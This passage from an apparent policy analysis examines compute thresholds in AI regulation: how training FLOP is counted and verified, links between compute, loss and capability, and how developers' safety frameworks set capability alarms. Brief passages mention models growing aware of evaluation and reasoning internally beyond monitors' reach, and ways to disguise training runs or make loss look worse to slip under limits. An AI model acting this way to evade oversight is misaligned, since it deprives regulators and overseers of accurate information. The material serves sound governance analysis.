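| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
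| Training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Safety evaluations and other diagnostic tests | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Most of these rules make sense individually. For example, if evaluations counted, a developer could stay under the threshold by testing less. Excluding failed experiments keeps the total tied to the finished model, although a company's research as a whole may use much more compute than the run that produces its product.

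Together, however, these rules can give very different totals for the same model. Suppose a company owns a 500-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. It uses this parent model to write 20 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best 2 trillion, and trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so writing the text takes 2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

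| What the company counts | Total for the new model |
|---|---|
| Training the new model only | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Also generating the text it kept | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also generating the text it discarded | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Also training the parent | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The guidelines require the third total, which is above the European threshold. But if the company publishes the generated text online, the wording seems to allow the first total, which is 25 times smaller. The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for a developer who finds the text online, but much less sense for the company that generated it.

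Generating synthetic data sometimes adds little to the compute used for training. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3.1 models with over 25 million synthetic examples. If each was 1,000 tokens long and the 405-billion-parameter model wrote ten for every one Meta kept (both the length and the ratio are guesses), generating them added about half a percent to the total training compute.

Merging models raises the count. A developer who trains three models separately at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and then averages their weights has to add the three runs together. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold, although each run alone is well below it.

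The annex on training compute does not mention reinforcement learning. Compute used to update the parameters clearly counts, at any stage of training. It is less clear whether the count includes the compute a model uses to generate attempts at a problem, before the developer rewards the good ones. These attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the general rule probably covers them. Generating them can also take most of the compute. If a model writes eight attempts for each one it learns from, and the attempts are equally long, generation takes 8 × 2 = 16 operations per parameter for every token learned, while the learning takes 6. A developer who counted only the parameter updates would miss nearly three-quarters of the total.

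Which compute is counted matters more now than when the European threshold was new. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and post-training for reasoning, and much of that compute often goes uncounted. Heim and Koessler wanted to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That reason is much weaker now, though their practical objection about fine-tuned copies still has force.

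The Commission uses the broad total above to decide whether a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. For the lower figure of 10²³ FLOP, which applies to ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. A developer who quotes a single number for "training compute" therefore has to say which total it is.

Chips can do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise ones, and they generally work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Switching a run from 16 to 8 bits can therefore halve the chip-hours without changing the FLOP total, so anyone who estimates compute from chip-hours has to know the number format to use the right peak speed.

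### Electricity, carbon, time and money

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists cost, duration and energy use as substitutes for compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, all three can be estimated from the 30.84 million chip-hours used in training.

Meta assumes 700 watts per chip, which gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The card describes this wattage as peak power adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 watts is also the rated power of the chip alone. Cooling, networking and ordinary processors would raise the actual electricity use, while chips running below their rated power would lower it.

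The card lists emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent by the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the grid that supplied the electricity. Dividing tonnes by kilowatt-hours gives about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. The same division gives 411 grams for the 8-billion-parameter model and 416 for the 70-billion one, so Meta apparently multiplied the chip-hours of all three by the same constant. The card links to a methodology, but mrchrisadams pointed out on the model's discussion page that the link seems to lead to a paper about Google (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*).

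Meta reports zero tonnes under the market-based method, which accounts for a company's clean electricity contracts, because it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy. The table below adds two cases with assumed grids to show how much the figure can vary.

| How and where the electricity is counted | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Tonnes for the same run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, market-based | 0 | 0 |
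| Grid with mostly hydro or nuclear power (assumed) | 30 | 650 |
| Meta, location-based | 414 | 8,930 |
| Grid with mostly coal power (assumed) | 700 | 15,100 |

The model in every row has the same weights, so any help it could give to someone planning a cyberattack is also the same. A threshold in tonnes of emissions, like those agencies apply to building projects, would therefore let a developer get below it by training next to a hydroelectric dam. This would help the climate but would not reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

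Emissions are still worth measuring as a harm in themselves. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) calls for standardised assessments, before a model's release, of its environmental effects over its whole life cycle, with independent verification instead of self-reporting. The paper deals mostly with the effects of AI's spread through the economy, and the electricity used in one training run is a poor measure of those.

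Duration by itself is nearly useless as a measure of a training run's size, because it depends on how many chips are used. A run of 30.84 million chip-hours takes 78 days on 16,384 chips, about the largest number Meta used at once, and would take twice as long on half as many chips, with the same result.

Cost is a better substitute, but it depends on the price of chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour the run costs $62 million, and at $4 it costs $123 million, so it could have fallen on either side of the $100 million threshold in New York's original bill. A company that owns its chips also has to decide how much of their purchase price to count toward one run. Electricity hardly affects the total, since 21.6 gigawatt-hours cost $1.7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

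The amount of compute allowed by a threshold in dollars also changes over time. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. If compute grew fourfold a year over the same period, each dollar bought about 1.7 times as many operations as the year before. At that rate, a fixed sum buys ten times as much compute after four and a half years, though this is rough because the two growth rates come from different sets of models. A threshold in energy has the same problem, because chips become more efficient.

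The number of chips in a data centre and its power supply measure what a developer could do, which is useful before a run begins. The cluster threshold in President Biden's revoked order, 10²⁰ operations per second, corresponds to about 101,000 H100s drawing 71 megawatts. Meta, using 16,384 chips with only a sixth of that capacity, still exceeded the European threshold for a training run several times over in 78 days. A large cluster may also be used mostly to answer customers' questions and not for training at all.

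### Checking a developer's figure from outside

Data on energy and chips are most useful for checking whether a developer's reported compute is plausible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the technical options, finds that the EU's rules, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on developers' self-reported figures. None of them established an independent technical way to verify those figures.

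One check is to compare two estimates that rest on different evidence, as with Llama above. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list this as one possible way to verify declared runs.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but the electricity meter for its H100s shows 21.6 gigawatt-hours over the same period. At 700 watts each, the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations with that much electricity. If the declaration covered all the chips' work, they ran at 7 percent of their peak speed, compared with around 40 percent for Meta, so an inspector would have good reason to ask what else they were doing.

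The developer's chips may also have served customers, run evaluations or trained several smaller models, none of which counts towards the model being measured. The meter therefore gives a rough ceiling on the compute, and the developer's records are needed to work out how much of it went into that model.

A cloud provider can estimate a run's size somewhat better, because its billing records already show how many chips each customer rented, of what type and for how long. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and a provider could set a warning at half that amount. Ansari rates such records as usable today. But the records don't cover developers with their own data centres, and a customer who splits a run between two providers may not trigger a warning at either.

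Software can also help identify what rented chips are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip activity recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. The post *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* describes a tool that estimates the number of operations from such signals. Its median error was 10.4 percent on ordinary runs and about 25 percent when the author tried to mislead it. In the worst case, it missed 41 percent of the compute, enough to make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP appear to be under the European threshold.

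Undeclared runs are harder to check because there is no reported figure to compare. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Power use can reveal the clusters. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to Ansari, while the chips for Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 275,000 a day at their rated power. Infrared images can show the heat of an undeclared data centre. But neither signal distinguishes AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm.

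The most direct solution would be a counter on the chip itself. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are designed for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. A tamper-proof version doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even a perfect counter would show only how many operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to decide which of them to count toward the model, using accounting rules like the Commission's.

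## Does a larger training run make a more dangerous model?

A regulator who knows exactly how many operations a training run took still has to infer how dangerous the model will be. That inference has three steps: from compute to prediction error, from error to ability, and from ability to harm. Researchers have measured the first step well, and the second less well and mostly after the fact. The third is largely an assumption, though a reasonable one.

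### From compute to prediction error

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss is a measure of how badly it does this on average. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. In its simplest form, this scaling law is

E = α × C^(−β)

where E is the error, C is the compute, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to a series of small runs. If β is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 percent.

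The curve is reliable enough for developers to publicly predict a run's loss before training. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team announced an expected loss of 2.252 before it started a run of 10²³ FLOP, and that the actual loss was lower. Announcing the figure in advance stopped the team from choosing a flattering curve afterwards. This was only one run, though, and it used a thousandth of the compute set by California's threshold.

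A scaling law holds for a given model design and training method, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. A developer can use it to predict the effect of ten times more compute when both stay the same, but it doesn't help a regulator compare two companies that use different designs or methods.

A company knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but not how capable the model will be. If it plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it can therefore notify the government, book evaluators and secure its servers before there are any weights to steal. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also suggest that courts could treat compute as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. That use wouldn't require a sharp threshold.

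### From prediction error to ability

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI paper by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a strong case for this step. It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on code that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps, scored about 0.91. According to Pachocki, models below 0.8 acquired "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematical results.

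The differences look tiny. If the scores use natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 means 2.1 tokens.

Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Pistillo and colleagues likewise allow for "occasional surprising leaps" in performance. This is a problem for anyone setting a threshold, because the curve can indicate that new abilities are coming but not whether they will include dangerous ones, such as writing better malware.

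In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that loss and ability would appear related even if everything about the models were just improving over time. He also notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He thinks OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training.

Loss then began to fall quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the decline at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, without separating the two. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and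 how much from better methods, which someone defending a compute threshold would want to know.

The best evidence against treating loss as a measure of ability comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures below are from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

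| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

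A limit on pre-training compute would probably have had the same flaw. GPT-4.5 came from another tenfold increase in pre-training, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and OpenAI quietly retired it. The company got further with o1 and o3 by adding a large amount of reinforcement learning to an existing pre-trained model. Counting that extra compute, as Europe's rules probably require, would narrow the compute gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the gap would close.

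As early as 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, an improved model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the Californian threshold.

### From ability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more harm from more capable models. Many abilities are dual-use, so a model that finds flaws in software for the people who maintain it can also find them for an attacker. People also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more harm.

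Both reasons are plausible, but they concern what a model could do. Danger also depends on what a model tends to do, and the little evidence available suggests that larger models behave better. IT之家 lists automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent system cards, where lower is better. The scores fall as the size of the pre-trained model increases, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

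Large models may still be unsafe. Kaplan warns that models have become more aware of being evaluated, which complicates the comparison. He also says that a stronger pre-trained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. A larger run may well produce a model that misbehaves less in tests but is harder to monitor outside them. The argument that larger runs produce more dangerous models holds up better for misuse by people, since a malicious user benefits from a model's ability whatever its own tendencies are.

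### The case against compute thresholds, and the reply

The best-known attack on compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, and that small models keep outperforming large ones. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion.

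The example weakens the case for using compute as a measure less than the parameter counts suggest. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The formula in the previous section gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Meta's model and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The better model had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about 5 times less compute. Still, a fivefold drop in compute in one year is large for a threshold that legislators revisit every few years.

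Hooker also complained that governments had picked their compute thresholds without evidence that danger begins there. She was right, and Heim and Koessler don't really dispute it. They write that the risk from models at different levels of compute is highly uncertain.

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly reply that Hooker misunderstood the thresholds' purpose, since they want compute only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the same year, argues that if regulators drop the threshold and measure dangerous abilities directly, they will have to run expensive evaluations on every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. The other available filters, such as the number of users, correlate even less with performance.

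This reply works against the complaint that many large models are harmless, but not against the one about dangerous models below the line.

Transformer argues that no model yet poses the dangers in question, and that they will probably appear first in the largest models. It proposed setting a threshold just above GPT-4 and testing every model that exceeded it. If evaluators found nothing dangerous, the threshold could be raised. That was sensible in 2024, when the most capable language models were consistently those with the most training compute. The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 weakens the argument. The argument also covers only the first appearance of a danger, and Transformer expressly leaves aside what to do when the same ability later spreads to smaller models.

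### How fast a fixed line loses its meaning

Capabilities spread to smaller models because developers need less and less compute for the same result, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. Estimates of its speed vary widely. Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold per year. A recent estimate is a 60-fold drop per year.

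Much of the difference comes from method. The high figure is based on how little compute a later model needs to match a benchmark score that an earlier model reached. Later models are more likely to have seen the benchmark's questions during training and to have been trained in reasoning, so this comparison can exaggerate progress. Estimates from pre-training alone understate progress because they leave out everything developers gain afterwards. For setting a threshold, 3 is probably too low and 60 too high. A rate of 6 is a useful middle case, though there is no special reason to choose it.

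If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen by a factor of g^t. The table applies this to the European threshold since mid-2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act.

| Yearly drop in compute needed | Time for a tenfold drop | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of mid-2024 | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
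| 3-fold | 25 months | 6.4 × 10²³ | $900,000 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 1.1 × 10²³ | $160,000 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | $500 |

The last row is hard to believe. If $500 of rented chips could reproduce one of the better models of 2024 from scratch, hobbyists would be doing it regularly. Perhaps a 60-fold drop can happen in one good year on one benchmark, but that rate can't have lasted two and a half years.

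The first two rows already show a serious problem. President Biden set his threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when no existing model had used that much compute. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, matching what 10²⁶ FLOP could produce then now takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold gives only limited time to prepare for a dangerous ability, though a lower threshold gives more. Suppose the ability first appears today in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to produce it falls threefold each year, developers could produce it with less than 10²⁶ FLOP after 25 months and less than 10²⁵ after 50. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the periods are 15 and 31 months. Developers can already train quite capable models below either threshold.

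Whether the trend continues depends on what drives it. Dwarkesh argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that most recent gains come from more and better training data, not cleverer algorithms. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and reasons that rivals could hardly keep up so well if the progress came from engineering secrets.

The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* reports that Gopher, a 2021 model, matches the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with about a tenth of the compute. The older model was more efficient, so the difference has no obvious algorithmic cause. This is weak evidence, because a language model wrote most of the comment. Still, average efficiency gains of 3 or 6 times a year don't show differences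 this large between developers, and a regulator has to deal with individual developers.

### How many models cross each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 published models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That year it forecast about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast, with 90 percent confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

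As compute gets cheaper, more and more developers cross the compute thresholds with models that are no longer remarkable. At the same time, models below the thresholds gain abilities that used to require crossing them.

These forecasts assume that developers will keep greatly increasing the compute they use, and they start from outside estimates of how much compute each model took. A December 2026 disclosure from Anthropic casts some doubt on both the assumption and the estimates.

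### Are the leading models near 10²⁷, or below 10²⁶?

According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, has said the same. This seems to conflict with the EconoTimes report on David Sacks's objections, which gives a figure of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for the leading models.

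The two claims can both be true. Kaplan's covers most Claude models, so a few large ones could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic releases small and medium-sized models as well as its biggest. Sacks was talking about the industry's leading models. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025. If it took ten times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, it used about 2 × 10²⁶. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a successor would pass 10²⁷ about 14 months later.

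Kaplan's claim is also plausible on its own. In 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (quoted on Willison's blog). At $2 per H100-hour and ordinary utilisation, $30 million to $50 million buys between 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A year of fourfold growth in training compute would bring a model of that class to about 10²⁶ FLOP, and some efficiency gains could easily have kept it below that.

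Neither figure comes with an explanation of what it includes. As the previous section showed, the total for a single model can vary by a factor of nearly 80 depending on what the developer counts, so the two figures could differ tenfold without either being wrong. Kaplan's figure might or might not include synthetic data, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, or the larger model that taught a smaller one.

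Thresholds are also harder to apply when several models share a pre-training run. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* speculates, based on models' answers to questions about dated events, that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards comes from the same pre-training run. The post acknowledges that this is speculation. Suppose a company pre-trains once with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then releases five models, each with a further 3 × 10²⁵ of post-training. California's rule adds the developer's later training to the original run, so each model comes to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. If the company instead divided the shared run among the five releases, it would report 4.6 × 10²⁵ for each, which is below the threshold.

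Each side's number also suits its argument about Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵. That threshold looks far too low if the best models are at 10²⁷, but barely low enough if strong models are at 5 × 10²⁵.

If Kaplan and McCandlish are right, the 10²⁶ threshold has lost much of its effect under California's method of counting. Most of Anthropic's releases for the year would not legally be frontier models, so they would not need the transparency report required with each new frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and still need a safety framework, as long as it had trained one model above the threshold. It publishes system cards for its smaller models anyway. A less forthcoming rival using the same methods could keep all its runs at 9 × 10²⁵ and would then need neither the reports nor the framework.

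The gap will matter more if legislators attach heavier duties to the same definition. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

### Repairing the line

Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, the Commission would have to cut the European threshold to about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations to match the level of ability it captured in mid-2024. Training runs of that size cost under a million dollars, so the threshold would also cover university groups and ordinary start-ups, most of whose models would be harmless.

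Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise the threshold rather than lower it. Evaluators may learn that models of a given size pose little risk, the number of small firms above the threshold will grow, and society may get better at withstanding attacks. Heim and Koessler leave open whether the threshold should rise or fall.

Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold could depend on what tests have found. As long as evaluators find nothing dangerous in models of a certain ability, regulators lose little by raising the threshold above those models, as Transformer proposed. Once evaluators find a dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall along with the compute needed to reproduce that ability. A single threshold can't rise for some dangers while falling for others, and as of 2026 evaluators may well have found dangerous abilities in some areas, such as hacking, but not in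 others.

Regulators would avoid constant changes to the law by adjusting for efficiency. They would multiply the number of operations in a run by how much more each one achieves than in a base year. Researchers call the result effective compute. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 counts as 7.8 × 10²⁶ in mid-2024 terms if efficiency triples each year, and as 4.4 × 10²⁷ if it grows sixfold. The result depends more on the multiplier than on the size of the run, and each company closely guards its true multiplier.

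Loss could be a more direct measure than compute, because it falls with better pre-training methods as well as with more compute. A developer can also forecast it before a run, as Marin did. Pachocki proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Companies need a shared test to share a limit. Microsoft has shown that sharing a test can work, at least between partners. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, as thezvi reports. Other laboratories don't have that dataset, and their models divide text into different tokens, which changes the score.

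The greater difficulty is that developers could game a limit based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises Kaplan's view that a developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model. Cutting compute to stay under a compute threshold usually does weaken it. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards even more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss together with the finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and its contribution to AI research.

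A separate threshold for biological data, like the one at 10²³ FLOP in President Biden's order, addresses one kind of danger. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is ten times that threshold and a hundredth of the order's general one. The general threshold alone would not cover a specialised model like this, however dangerous its designs might be. But the biological threshold applies only when the training data is "primarily biological". A developer can avoid it by mixing in enough ordinary text, and a general model can learn a great deal of biology from a small part of its data. Still, the separate threshold places little burden on the industry, because few developers train such models, and it is odd that neither California nor New York copied it.

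The last option is a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, for instance at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning found that this keeps the workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, which is very attractive for an agency with a fixed staff. But it has the same weakness as the rising threshold that Sacks wants, since dangerous models escape scrutiny once larger runs raise the threshold above them. It also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used. The threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP if that run took 10²⁷ but 10²⁵ if it took 10²⁶, so the argument between Sacks and Anthropic would reappear when the rule was applied.

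Some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a clause covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer called this "a bit of a fudge" but supported it. The clause is probably the most useful of these fixes, because only it can cover a dangerous general-purpose model no matter how little compute went into it. The developer of a small model would have to compare its abilities with those of models above the threshold, so it would need to run at least a cheap test before anyone decided whether the expensive ones were necessary.

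## Which tests of capability show that a model matters?

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because a model can get better at law exams and translation without becoming more useful to a terrorist. The designers of a capability threshold therefore start with a particular disaster and work backwards to an ability that a model would need to contribute to it. Then they look for a way to test that ability.

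### From a disaster to a test score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets out most of the steps for assessing the danger from biological weapons. In its scenario, someone with modest training makes and releases a known pathogen. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. "New" means the same people could not have caused the harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

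The designers then ask what stops most attackers today. OpenAI's tests divide making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker has to succeed at all five, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In an invented example, suppose a novice's chances are 90, 50, 10, 40 and 50 percent, which gives an overall chance of 0.9 percent. A model that raises the chance at the first stage to 100 percent raises the overall chance to 1 percent, while one that raises the chance at the third stage from 10 to 50 percent raises the overall chance to 4.5 percent.

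The threshold should therefore describe an ability that removes the bottleneck. OpenAI's lower level for biology, High, covers a model that can give novices (people with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. The fixed year keeps the standard from rising whenever a slightly better model comes out.

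A test for this ability should concentrate on the difficult stages. Experts in the field write OpenAI's questions, which cover topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which may involve expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or a laboratory study.

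According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta has used a variant that starts from intolerable outcomes. Evaluators ask whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to such an outcome. This helps with abilities that have both good and bad uses, because the scenario stays the same as models change.

The last step is a margin for error. Developers test only now and then, and an attacker may get more out of a model than the evaluators did. The score that raises an alarm should therefore be lower than the score that indicates danger. A simple version is

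A = T − g × t − e

where T is the dangerous score, g the number of points that models gain per month, t the months between tests, and e the points that a better-equipped attacker could add. If T is 70, models gain 3 points a month, six months pass between tests and an attacker could add 10 points, the alarm belongs at 42.

Real progress can be much faster than that. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports two scores from a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November, a gain of about 16 points a month. At that rate, even with tests every three months, the alarm in the example would have to be set at 11, and almost any useful model would set it off.

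Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level of capability and calls the gap between them a "safety buffer". The company may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also reset the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. Resetting the threshold can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company did it for that reason or for convenience.

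An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024 the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the novices managed in the laboratory

A model can answer hard questions about laboratory work without helping a beginner do it. The only randomised laboratory trial of this assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. On the main task, 5.2 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

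At about the same time, OpenAI was treating its own system as able to help novices. It released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with a High biology rating, Axios reports. The trial showed no sign of such help on its main task.

The result also doesn't rule out that AI helped. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four successes with AI and five without. A rough 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have almost doubled the novices' success rate, which would matter a great deal for the risk from pathogens.

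Written tests probably overstate how much a model helps beginners, because each question already describes the problem clearly. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something went wrong, describe it to the model, judge the answer and follow the advice by hand. Still, the models in the trial are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. A laboratory study is much better evidence than a written test, but it takes so long that developers have usually released better models by the time it is finished.

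### Three companies, three sets of levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published policy of this kind, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The table compares the three best-known policies.

| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | A Tracked and a Critical level, which also cover nuclear and radiological threats | CB-1: known weapons. CB-2: novel weapons |
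| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws across many hardened systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | A Critical level only | The policy's version history mentions no threshold |
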